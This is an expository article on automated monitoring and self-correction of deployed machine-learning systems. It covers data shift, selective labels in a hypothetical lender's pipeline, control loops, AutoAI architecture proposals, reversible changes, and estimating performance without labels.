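# Automated monitoring and self-adjustment of deployed AI systems

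## What it means for a deployed AI system to monitor and correct itself

Automated monitoring and self-adjustment means using software to monitor a deployed AI system and repair it, with little or no human work, when it stops performing as it should. Before release, developers test the system against a stated standard of accuracy, fairness or safety. After release, its performance can fall below that standard, which is called a deviation. A monitor is any procedure that estimates from live data whether a deviation has occurred. A self-adjusting system also takes corrective action, such as retraining a model, returning to an earlier version, repairing a data feed or handing decisions over to people.

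### Why a test at release expires

Developers of ordinary software test it before each release, and most of the results remain valid as long as nobody changes the code. Diethe, Borchert and colleagues (2019) argued in *Continual Learning in Practice*, a design paper from Amazon, that this routine fails for machine learning. A model's performance depends on its input data, which keep changing, so they argued that test results from release become invalid even if the code stays the same. The team proposed "progression testing", which means rerunning the tests when the data change, by analogy with regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests when the code changes. Co-author Neil Lawrence now leads a group at Cambridge that calls the wider aim AutoAI.

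The notion of risk, or expected loss, makes the argument exact. Write X for the input to a model f, Y for the true outcome (the label), and ℓ for a loss function that assigns a number to each mistake. At time t the cases come from a distribution Pₜ, and the risk is

Rₜ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pₜ.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. The release test estimates R₀(f). An accuracy standard sets a maximum for Rₜ(f) at every later t, and a fairness standard might limit the difference in risk between two groups. Rₜ(f) can rise even if the model f stays the same, because risk also depends on Pₜ, the distribution of the data at time t.

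### Three kinds of data shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). Data shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. Suppose a hypothetical credit model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. With nine salaried applicants for every self-employed one, its overall error rate is 6.5%. If the self-employed share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though nothing about either group has changed. A shift in the other direction would lower it.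 A shift is harmful only if it pushes performance below the standard.

Label shift means P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In flu season, more patients have flu, but a patient with flu has the same symptoms as in July. A diagnostic model built on summer frequencies will understate the probability of flu all winter.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now goes with a different outcome. After a city bans older diesel cars, for example, a ten-year-old diesel sells for less than one of the same age and mileage did a year earlier. Definitions differ slightly on whether P(X) must stay fixed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, requires that it does. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, require only that P(Y|X) change. The looser definition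 fits practice better, since a recession, for example, changes both who applies for a loan and how likely each applicant is to repay.

### A lender's pipeline

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and processes each one with three components in sequence. A document reader extracts the applicant's income, employer and existing debts from uploaded payslips and bank statements. A default-risk model uses this information to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. An approval rule grants the loan if that probability is below a cut-off. The lender learns the outcome of each loan after 12 months, but it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

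All three shifts can originate outside this lender, but a fault in its own systems can look just like one. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) separates changes in the population from changes in the pipeline that records it. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls if people listen less, in which case more subscribers really are about to leave and the model may need retraining. It also falls if a failed database join fills the activity counts with zeros, but then subscribers' behaviour is unchanged and engineers need to fix the join.

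Mistaking a data fault for a real change in the population makes performance estimates measurably less accurate. One common way to estimate performance without labels assumes that only the population has changed. Leest and colleagues tested this method on a music model scored from 0 to 1. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when they simulated a real drop in listening, and by 0.16 when they simulated a broken data join. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

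The lender also gets its labels late. If the default-risk model goes wrong today, the first complete outcomes arrive in a year, after 120,000 more applications. A surrogate label can shorten the wait. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions hospital readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for outcomes at 90 days, and a lender could count missed instalments in the first three months. But the link between the early sign and the final outcome can also drift, and checking it still takes a full year.

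Waiting does not help with refused applicants, because outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected, a problem known as "selective labels". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 of 59,593 applications at random, including people it would normally have turned away. Among the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of arrears, compared with 66% in the random sample. In a simulation from the same paper, testing on accepted borrowers alone predicted that about 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. These figures come from one high-risk lender and one set of synthetic data, but data on accepted borrowers should understate risk much more widely,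 because approval removes the cases that a model rates as riskiest.

The same gap affects fairness and retraining. A lender can calculate the difference in approval rates between two groups from its records, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that any fairness measure that depends on who would have repaid also needs the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which retraining only on accepted people leads to a model arbitrarily far from the one that full outcomes would support.

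Statistical correction can fill some of the hole. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that one can recover the risk in a new population from selectively labelled old data, given four conditions:

- among people with the same recorded features, selection had nothing to do with the outcome;
- the relation of outcome to features is the same in both populations;
- every kind of person had some chance of selection;
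- the old population covers the kinds of people in the new one.

No data can directly test the first two conditions. The lender's approval rule violates the third, since an applicant above a strict cut-off has no chance of a loan. Approving a small random sample of applicants, as Monedo did, would restore that condition, but the lender would lose money on bad loans.

### The control loop

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that corrects its own results. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, a dial sets the target, a switch compares the two, and a boiler adds heat, which changes what the thermometer measures next. Engineers call these parts the sensor, the standard, the controller and the actuator. The centrifugal governor of a steam engine has the same parts. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve.

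Kephart and Chess (2003) applied the idea to software in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They worked at IBM and feared that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to maintain. They modelled their design on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates body temperature without conscious effort. An "autonomic manager" monitors a managed element, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. Later authors abbreviate this loop to MAPE-K. Analysis and planning together serve as the controller. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes analysis as examining the situation and the options, and planning as working out how to carry out the best option. *Harmonica* (2026), a test bed that applies the loop to machine-learning models, keeps incoming data, the user's goals and earlier model versions in the shared knowledge,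 so that it can reuse an earlier model when earlier conditions return.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Autonomic computing | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer | Monitor | Logs of applications and decisions; repayments a year later |
| Standard | Dial setting | Goals in the shared knowledge | Highest acceptable error rate and widest acceptable gap between groups |
| Controller | Switch | Analyse and plan | Software that judges whether performance has slipped and picks a remedy |
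| Actuator | Boiler | Execute | Retraining, rollback, a repair to the document reader, referral to staff |

The thermostat analogy is useful partly because of where it fails. A thermometer measures the quantity that the thermostat regulates within minutes. The lender's best measure arrives a year late and excludes everyone it refused, and a controller that acts on old readings can overcorrect. The lender also has several possible remedies, some of which make matters worse, whereas a cold room only needs heat. The standard itself can also be wrong. Kephart and Chess warned that automation would reduce human errors overall but magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying the goals.

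### Four separate tasks

Kephart and Chess illustrated self-repair with the example of an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new modules are installed, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. Another program then analyzes log files and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module. The example involves four tasks: noticing a deviation, finding its cause, choosing a corrective action and checking that the action worked. Their order can vary (here the rollback comes before the diagnosis), and people can do some of them.

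Rauba and colleagues built the same division into their framework for models that repair themselves, with stages for monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. In their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, a model that predicts diabetes gets worse. The diagnosis stage assigns a 95% probability to bad data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting. The adaptation stage then proposes either deleting impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retraining, or adding new combinations of the inputs. The testing stage compares both options on fresh data and keeps the first. A second example shows why diagnosis matters. If a faulty sensor scrambles 80% of the labels in one batch, a system that automatically retrains on that batch ends up worse than one that does nothing.

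Suppose that average recorded income among the lender's applicants drops by 8% in March. A monitor on the income field will detect the drop but not its cause. A large local employer may have cut wages, or a payroll firm may have redesigned its payslips and the document reader now misses overtime. Wage cuts might call for retraining. If the reader is at fault, retraining would fit the model to the misread incomes, and the model would be wrong again once the reader was repaired. A clerk can find out which happened in an afternoon by rereading fifty payslips. Confirming that the default predictions are back within the standard takes another 12 months, because that check needs the same labels that were missing at the start.

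### False alarms, missed deviations and delay

Suppose a deviation begins at time κ and the monitor raises its alarm at time τ. If τ comes before κ, or if there is no deviation, the alarm is false. If no alarm comes within the period that matters, the monitor has missed the deviation. Otherwise, the detection delay is τ − κ, measured in days or cases. For the lender, a delay of one month means 10,000 applications.

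Statisticians usually measure false alarms by the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. If the lender checks once a month and the average run length is 24 checks, it should expect a false alarm about every two years. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the mathematics, explains that a higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a real change. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) describes the normal procedure, which is to fix an acceptable run length and then make the delay as short as possible. False alarms are more harmful in a self-adjusting system because, besides taking up an engineer's time, they can trigger a change to a model that was working.

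Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days on a public dataset of incomes. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index, a comparison of histograms that credit scorers often use, raised an alarm on all 30 days, although nothing had changed. With 200 cases a day, it did so on fewer than two days on average. The lender's total of some 330 applications a day looks large enough, but a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants supplies only about 33, too few for the index to be useful in a daily fairness check on that group. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed, since another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced.

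This study is small and not entirely consistent. Singh writes that a standard correction for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables list the same counts with and without the correction. Singh also counts an alarm as false only if the data have not changed at all. If alarms are judged by whether performance has suffered, an alarm about a real but harmless shift is also false, so a monitor that only compares data will have more false alarms than such experiments report.

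### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A design proposal can show which parts a self-maintaining system needs and how they would fit together. Diethe and colleagues offer one, and concede that each component is a large undertaking in itself. Other kinds of work are needed to show whether the assembled system would keep to its standard. Theoretical guarantees apply only when their conditions hold. Ulichney and Coston's result, for example, depends on two untestable conditions, so someone at the lender would have to argue from knowledge of the business that they hold.

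In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows when the fault began and what damage it did, which is necessary for measuring delays or counting missed deviations. But the researcher also chooses the faults. Singh shifted a single feature, age. Leest and colleagues used several real datasets but simulated the pipeline faults. Good results in these experiments show that a method catches faults of that type, but not how common those faults are in production.

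Studies of systems in use examine real faults and their consequences. They rarely compare the outcome with what would have happened without the monitor or the correction, and their data has the same late and missing labels as the systems they study. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen, sometimes one that no experimenter had thought to simulate. They don't show how often failures happen, because nobody counts the systems that ran without trouble and organisations have some control over what they disclose. Surveys of practice record what engineers say they do. They are the best available guide to how common monitoring is, but a poor guide to how well it works, because a team can't report a deviation it missed.

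## Design proposals: AutoAI and architectures for self-maintaining systems

Neil Lawrence, a former director of machine learning at Amazon, begins his case for AutoAI with how big companies organise their programmers. In his talk *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, he cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book in which Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because everyone has to spend time bringing the newcomers up to speed. Companies avoid much of this communication through "separation of concerns". They divide a large system into services, specify each service's inputs and outputs, and give each one to a single team, which can then work without knowing much about the rest.

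In Lawrence's view, the drawback is that nobody looks after the system as a whole. His example in *Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) is a bank that forecasts a customer's income and spending and uses the forecasts to set loan terms. If a separate service produces each forecast, the bank can make decisions that nobody inside it understands. It then struggles to give customers the explanations that Lawrence says European data protection law requires.

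Testing each component separately does not solve this. Suppose the hypothetical lender's document reader understates income on 5% of payslips in each of two groups of applicants, so it passes a test for equal treatment, and the approval rule applies the same cut-off to everyone. In the first group, 10% of applicants are close enough to the cut-off for such an error to cause a rejection, compared with 40% in the second. The lender would then wrongly reject 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second. Lawrence argues that researchers need to move from fair, interpretable and transparent ("FIT") models to FIT systems. A guarantee for the whole system would need criteria that compose, meaning that if each part meets them, the combination does too.

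### Technical debt, intellectual debt and entanglement

Technical debt is the maintenance work that programmers store up by building a system quickly. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain coined "intellectual debt" for the related problem of relying on a system without knowing why it works. Lawrence summarizes technical debt as the inability to maintain a complex software system and intellectual debt as the inability to explain it.

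Sculley and colleagues also described entanglement. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter the effect of all the others. The same problem occurs between components. Diethe and colleagues point out that a team may not dare to replace a poor model because engineers may have calibrated later components to its outputs.

For example, suppose the lender's default-risk model gives a probability of 15% to applicants who default 10% of the time, and managers have found that a cut-off of 15% produces acceptable losses. A more accurate model would give the same applicants 10%. If the lender switches to that model and nobody lowers the cut-off, it will start approving applicants whose true risk is as high as 15%, and its losses will rise even though the model has improved.

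Lawrence expects the lasting difficulty with intellectual debt to come from interactions between components, especially after teams have put a service to new uses and forgotten its original purpose. He disagrees with Zittrain, who, by his account, traces the debt to individual models that people can't interpret. Lawrence thinks a team can mostly deal with a single model by monitoring and retraining it, which he and Diethe call "progression testing". Statisticians can approximate the model with a straight line near the case of interest, change one input to see whether the decision changes, or build validation sets that test for accuracy and fairness. The best teams already do these things, so he counts the failure to do them as technical debt, a matter of maintenance.

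He may be too optimistic about single models, because a validation set needs outcomes, which the lender gets a year late for approved applicants and never for the rest. But his point about interactions doesn't depend on this, because even a lender with perfect tests for each component would miss the gap between groups in the payslip example.

### The 2019 reference architecture

Lawrence, Diethe and their colleagues at Amazon wanted "zero-touch" machine learning, in which nobody has to maintain deployed models by hand. Facebook and Uber had already built platforms that helped their engineers put models into production. The Amazon team worried that releasing models faster without monitoring them afterwards would only add to technical debt. The team proposed a "hypervisor", a system that creates, monitors and maintains other models.

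Suppose the lender has installed this architecture, and average recorded income drops by 8% in March because the document reader misses overtime on the payroll firm's new payslips.

Applications enter as a continuous stream of records. The team chose streams because a streaming system can also process batches, while a batch system can't process a stream. A component called the sketcher thins out the stream when the later stages can't handle all of it. The simplest sketcher keeps a random sample, whose standard error is proportional to 1/√s for s records, so 1,000 records give an error of about 3%. The lender's 330 or so applications a day need no thinning. A larger firm that samples 1,000 records would have to be careful with minorities, because a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has only 100 records and an error of about 10%.

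Next, a joiner matches each prediction with its label when the label arrives. Even after a year, this does little to expose the payslip fault. Missing overtime makes reliable applicants look risky, so the lender refuses some of them and never learns that they would have repaid. The fault shows up in the labels only as some approved borrowers repaying more often than the model predicted.

The data monitoring component compares new inputs with old ones. It reports at least the type of shift, its size and the uncertainty of the estimate, and ideally which input changed most. In March it would correctly identify income. It would probably also report a covariate shift, because a misread payslip and a real pay cut look identical in the income column. A second component, prediction monitoring, runs the same kinds of test on the model's outputs and would detect a rise in the average predicted risk.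 This component also records the system's circumstances, including the time since the last retraining, the cost of retraining again and the value of accurate predictions.

A set of databases stores earlier models, the history of training runs, diagnostic logs and a reservoir of validation data, which the designers weight towards recent cases. This weighting helps when the world has changed, but it fills the reservoir with faulty records when a component has broken. A model that had learned to compensate for missing overtime would do well on those records, but badly once somebody had fixed the reader.

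The trainer wraps the team's existing training program. It can search automatically for better settings, and it stores the details of each run. The predictor then deploys the new model.

All of this information goes to the policy engine, which chooses the corrective action. Diethe and colleagues give four examples: retraining, keeping the existing model, rolling back to an earlier one, and transfer learning, which adapts a model from one setting to another. None of them repairs the payslip fault, because the reader has to be updated to handle the new layout. Engineers could add that action to the list, but the policy engine would still need information identifying the reader as the faulty component, which a monitor that only compares the income column over time can't supply. The framework for self-healing machine learning by Rauba and colleagues puts a separate diagnosis stage at this point.

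The simplest policy engine is a set of fixed rules. Diethe and colleagues think this will be enough for some simple cases, but they would prefer an engine that uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow. The engine would get the current state from the monitors and its reward from business results. The designers accept that it would make poor decisions while it was learning. Learning would be especially hard at the lender, because an engine that acted once a month would get only 12 attempts a year, and the full result of each would not be known for another year.

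### When to retrain, and on which data

Diethe and colleagues name four problems that any automatic retraining has to solve. The first, which they call "horizon", is how quickly new data should enter the model and how long old data stay relevant. Newer data are usually better, but they note that a retailer may learn more from the same season last year than from last month. The lender has less choice, because its newest complete outcomes are a year old.

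"Cadence" is the question of when to retrain. Answering it requires an estimate of the current state of the world, a list of possible actions, and a policy that selects the best action for each state. Cadence is closely tied to the expense of retraining and the risk of leaving the model alone.

A simplified version of the trade-off shows what the policy engine has to know. Suppose that n cases will arrive before the next review, that each mistake costs L on average, and that retraining costs C. Retraining pays for itself if

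n · L · (R_old − R_new) > C,

where R_old and R_new are the error rates of the existing and retrained models on those cases. With 10,000 applications, £500 per mistake and £20,000 for retraining and checking, the error rate has to fall by more than 0.4 percentage points for the work to pay off within a month. The lender knows n and C quite well and can make a reasonable guess at L. It can't measure the current difference between the error rates for another year.

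The remaining problem is provenance, the ability to trace a decision back to its causes. If an applicant complains in June about a refusal in March, the lender needs the payslip, the income the reader extracted from it, the version of the risk model and the cut-off on that day to explain the refusal. The 2019 design provides logs and a database of old models for this purpose. But a full explanation depends on the data that passed between the components, which ordinary service software often doesn't keep.

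### Data-oriented architecture

In ordinary service software, components exchange requests and replies but hide the data behind the replies, which makes services easy to maintain separately. Good data management, however, requires exposing that data. *Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues, 2023) calls this conflict the "data dichotomy", a term taken from earlier work.

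In a data-oriented architecture, components read from shared, recorded streams of data and write their results back to them instead of calling each other, so the history of the whole system is available for inspection. The Cambridge group adds that components should store and process data locally where they can, sharing with nearby machines before turning to a central server, and that new components should be able to join without a redesign.

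In the lender's case, the reader would write every extracted field to a stream, and the risk model would subscribe to it. An engineer or a program could then sort the March records by payroll firm and see that overtime had disappeared from only one firm's payslips, which a general pay cut wouldn't explain.

Lawrence's team at Amazon built a programming language called Milan for systems like this, and released it as open-source software. Tom Borchert, who led the work, describes three parts: an algebra that encodes the relations between data streams, a library for writing programs in that algebra, and a compiler that turns them into applications for Flink, a stream-processing system. The algebra is the important part. In simplified notation of this kind, the lender's pipeline would be

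fields = read(documents)

p = f(fields, θ)

decision = approve if p < c, otherwise refuse,

where p is the predicted probability of default, θ stands for the parameters of the risk model and c is the cut-off. Components can't keep hidden information of their own that affects the rest of the system, so programmers have to declare even θ as an input. The record then shows which version of the model produced each decision.

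Lawrence compares the result to a tube map for data. Software can follow the map backwards from a decision and list every input that affected it, including inputs no engineer on the project knew about. It can also generate new statistical tests for that decision after release, which matters because people use services in ways the original testers never imagined. He suggests that mathematicians could use the map to prove that a decision doesn't use a protected characteristic such as race. Such a proof would cover only direct use. A postcode can stand in for race, and Lawrence notes that EU lending rules also forbid indirect use.

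### Models of the models

The map shows how data travel but not whether the results are good. To assess the results, Lawrence proposes meta-models, which are statistical models of other components. The simplest is a detector that raises an alarm when a service's output looks unusual. A more ambitious one is the statistical emulator, which learns to reproduce a component's behaviour and estimates its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty is too large, engineers can run the original component instead.

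In *FIT Machine Learning Systems*, another of his talks, Lawrence describes joining emulators into chains, which he calls "deep emulation". Write s(fields | document) for an emulator of the lender's reader and s(p | fields) for an emulator of its risk model. The chain combines them by averaging over everything that the reader might have extracted:

s(p | document) = ∫ s(p | fields) s(fields | document) d(fields).

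Uncertainty from the first stage carries through to the second. Suppose the first emulator estimates that the new payslip layout lowers recorded income by 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The second estimates that each 1% drop in income raises the predicted probability of default by 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two errors are independent, the chain predicts a rise of 0.8 points with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The lender would learn within days that a new layout probably affects its decisions, and roughly how much, without waiting for any loan to default.

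However, each emulator is built to answer a particular question, and the number of possible questions grows exponentially in a large system. Software would therefore have to build and replace emulators automatically. Lawrence calls this "highly ambitious", but argues that the intermediate steps would be useful because they would allow automated monitoring of the system's accuracy and fairness. Cabrera and colleagues returned to the idea in 2023, calling it a "shadow system", but still described it as little more than a concept. It needs better methods for fitting emulators to software and for passing uncertainty from one emulator to another.

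The same paper gives some evidence on how engineers design real systems. Cabrera and colleagues narrowed 34,932 papers to 45 that described deployed machine-learning systems in enough detail. Most of the 45 papers never mentioned data-oriented architecture, but 60% of the systems made full use of shared data, and a third had components that communicated entirely through it. Only one system, a robot platform, used the shared data for monitoring. It kept a history of its own status and surroundings and used that history to predict future conditions.

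The survey only weakly supports the monitoring case. It shows that engineers often find shared data practical, mainly for handling large volumes quickly, but have hardly tried the use that matters most for AutoAI. It also covers only published systems, and its authors judged how closely each one followed their own principles. The group has run separate experiments on whether recorded data flows help locate faults.

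### From AutoAI to self-sustaining software

The AutoAI Research Team's *Machine Learning from Innovation to Deployment* (2022) sets out a research agenda for the Cambridge programme. It covers models that fit better into larger systems, new software architectures, data-oriented infrastructure and working practices, and changes in organisations, law and policy. The last two go well beyond the Amazon design, which was purely technical. The agenda's goals include redeploying systems automatically as well as monitoring them.

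Lawrence wants small teams to be able to run such systems. His example is SafeBoda, a company in Kampala that matches passengers with motorcycle taxis. He argues that if only large firms can afford to maintain machine learning, places with fewer resources will depend on technology that outsiders designed for other problems.

By 2024 the group had widened its aim from machine-learning models to software in general. In *Self-sustaining Software Systems (S4)*, Cabrera, Paleyes and Lawrence (2024) argue that earlier self-adjusting software works well for simple targets such as response time, but lacks the information to handle goals such as fairness or accountability because it learns only from its own operation. They propose also giving it information about what its designers intended and what software engineers have learned elsewhere.

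Their design puts the requirements and design decisions in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The lender's graph might record that the reader supplies income to the risk model and that "income" includes overtime. The running system would use a data-oriented architecture. One software agent would translate the system's recorded data into further facts, for example that overtime has been missing from one firm's payslips since 3 March. A second would pass the graph to a language model that encodes general engineering knowledge, and use its answers to extend the graph. Staff could then ask in ordinary language why refusals had gone up. A third would compare the system's behaviour with its goals, choose and make a change, and monitor the effect.

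This improves on the 2019 design for the payslip fault, because the graph would contain a definition of income that the fault contradicts. A monitor that only compares this month's incomes with last month's has no such definition to check against. But somebody has to write the definition and update it when the lender changes its policy. Turning raw data into reliable facts is also an open research problem, as the paper acknowledges.

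The work is continuing. The University of Cambridge lists a 2025 journal paper by Lawrence, Cabrera and others, *Requirements Are All You Need*, on end-user software engineering, the study of how people who aren't professional programmers create software. Cabrera's CV lists a doctoral project on interpretable self-sustaining systems that began in October 2025, with Lawrence as co-supervisor. Cabrera, who also uses the surname Cabrera-Jojoa, says he is now aiming for AI systems that adapt by themselves while people keep control of them.

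### Making a change reversible

Any system that changes itself will sometimes make a bad change. Engineers limit the damage with versioning, shadow running, staged release and rollback, as they do when people make the changes.

Versioning means keeping every earlier state of the system so that somebody can restore it. The 2019 architecture does this for models, but that isn't enough because the components are entangled. If the lender restores last year's risk model and keeps this year's cut-off, it gets a combination that nobody has tested. The lender has to save the reader, the model and the cut-off as a set, along with a record of the training data.

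In shadow running, a new model receives the same live cases as the old one, and the system records the new model's answers without acting on them. (Cabrera and colleagues use "shadow system" for a network of emulators.) Suppose the lender runs a new risk model this way for a month and the two models disagree on 400 of the 10,000 applications. Staff can read those 400 files before the new model affects anyone. But they can't find out whether applicants approved only by the new model would have repaid, because the lender still uses the old model's decisions and rejects them.

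Staged release, often called a canary release, lets the new model decide a small share of real cases first. At 5%, it would handle 500 applications a month. If it proved faulty after three months, it would have decided 1,500 applications instead of 30,000. However, faults take longer to detect with fewer cases. If the new model approves half of its 500 applications and 5% of those borrowers default, the standard error of the measured default rate is about 1.4 percentage points. A rise from 5% to 7% could easily go unnoticed in one month's loans, even after all the outcomes were known.

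Rollback returns the system to a saved version. It is fast and needs no diagnosis, so it is an attractive automatic first response. However, it only helps if an earlier version suits current conditions, and it doesn't reverse decisions the system has already made, such as approving a loan or wrongly refusing an applicant.

Sometimes no saved version of a model is suitable. Muccini and Vaidhyanathan (2021), in *Software Architecture for ML-based Systems*, describe a ticketing system they helped build for the Uffizi Gallery in Florence. The system cut queues from hours to minutes. Its model had an error rate of 0.02 after two years of data collection, and the museum used it on free Sundays for more than 20 months, until the pandemic closed the building in February 2020. When museums began to reopen, nobody knew how many visitors would come or how long they would stay. Muccini and Vaidhyanathan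 doubted they could still trust the model or the old data, so no saved version would have helped. They expected to need new measurements of visitor flow, possibly from extra cameras, and changes to the software that used the predictions.

### Objections to the designs

The AutoAI papers are mostly designs and position statements. Diethe and colleagues describe an architecture but report no trial of it, and the 2024 proposal for self-sustaining software presents a research agenda. Milan is working software, which shows that programmers can write systems in this style. The papers make a good case that a company could organise its systems this way, but they don't measure whether such a system detects deviations sooner, or corrects them better, than an ordinary one with a competent team.

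This gap matters most for the objection about cost. Diethe and colleagues admit that a team with an established pipeline would find it extremely hard to adopt the whole architecture. They reply that the design is modular, so a team can adopt one component at a time, and that they "feel strongly" that the investment would pay off. The first reply is good, since the lender could, for instance, add data monitoring without changing the rest of its system. The second is a prediction that nobody can check without figures for the cost of migration and the losses the architecture would prevent. A data-oriented architecture is also harder to adopt in pieces, because tracing a decision through the whole system requires every component on the path to record its data. Cabrera and colleagues add that engineers have long experience of running service-based systems and no comparable body of knowledge about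 data-oriented ones.

Shared data also creates a privacy problem. The streams that let an engineer trace a faulty payslip contain everybody's payslips, and an intruder could read the data or change the system's behaviour. The 2023 survey suggests restricting access and processing data close to the people it describes. It cites a crowd-monitoring project that removed identifying details from phone signals before sending them to a central server. It also mentions homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but concedes that this is often too computationally demanding for small devices. Anonymous records would work for counting people in a square but less well for the lender, which must be able to explain a refusal to the applicant concerned and needs to know who belongs to which group to test for fairness.

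Cabrera, Paleyes and Lawrence acknowledge a further difficulty with language models, which can give different answers to the same question and can fluently state falsehoods or introduce bugs. Their main reply is that the language model would not make decisions alone. The agent that changes the system would build on established methods, such as automated software testing, and consult the language model as one source of information, while the knowledge graph would supply facts about the actual system. They still regard critical systems as a hard case. The safeguard also depends on whether a change can be tested. An automated test can confirm that a repaired reader extracts overtime from the new payslips, because the right answer is printed on the page, but no such test exists for a change to the risk model until the outcomes of the loans are known.

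## Theory: estimating performance before the true outcomes are known

The lender has old applications with known outcomes and new ones without, and it wants to use both to estimate how accurate its default-risk model is now. Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain profile repaid before a recession, and the model predicts repayment for all of them. In the recession, only 60% repay, so the model's accuracy on these applicants drops from 90% to 60%. But if the same mix of people keeps applying, the inputs and predictions look the same as before, so no test on the inputs can detect the drop, however many applications the lender collects.

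### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and outcomes, P₀(X, Y), and the new distribution of inputs, Pₜ(X), an analyst can calculate the accuracy of every possible classifier only if these two distributions also determine Pₜ(Y|X), the new relation of outcome to input.

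To see why, suppose that two different relations fit everything the analyst knows. One gives an applicant with features x a probability p(x) of repaying, and the other gives p′(x). Now take a classifier that predicts default wherever p(x) is higher than p′(x), and repayment wherever it is lower. Its error rate is higher under p than under p′ by

E[|p(X) − p′(X)|], averaged over the new inputs,

and nothing the analyst knows can show which error rate is the real one. In the recession, p is 0.6 and p′ is 0.9, a difference of 30 percentage points.

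Accuracy can be easier to estimate for a particular model than for the classifier in the proof, because the lender needs only the overall share of correct predictions, not the repayment rate of every kind of applicant. But estimating that share still requires labels or an assumption, and Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method works for every kind of shift.

The same problem affects systems that return a set of possible outcomes, which should contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if the shift is unrestricted, old labels and new inputs aren't enough to guarantee such a rate for each outcome separately without adding unnecessary outcomes to the sets. The lender's system could then answer "repay or default" for many applicants, which is true but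 useless. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a limit on how far the rate can fall short, which can be calculated without labels. The limit comes from two extreme cases, a model whose predictions carry no information about the outcomes and one whose probabilities are exactly right. It may overstate the shortfall if nobody knows what kind of shift has occurred.

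### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the relation of outcome to input stays the same, so old outcomes remain informative and only the mix of cases needs adjusting. Importance weighting counts each old case more or less heavily according to how much more or less common its kind has become:

Rₜ(f) = E₀[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = Pₜ(x)/P₀(x),

where E₀ is the average over the old data.

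Suppose the lender once approved 1,000 applicants at random, so it knows which of them defaulted. A simplified risk model flags anyone who has recently missed a payment on another debt as a likely defaulter.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model was wrong about 45 people who repaid and 40 who defaulted, an error rate of 8.5% across 1,000 cases. This month it flags 27% of applicants instead of 10.5%. Flagged cases therefore get a weight of 0.27/0.105, or about 2.57, and the others get 0.73/0.895, or about 0.82. The weighted number of errors is 45 × 2.57 + 40 × 0.82 ≈ 148, so the estimated error rate is 14.8%.

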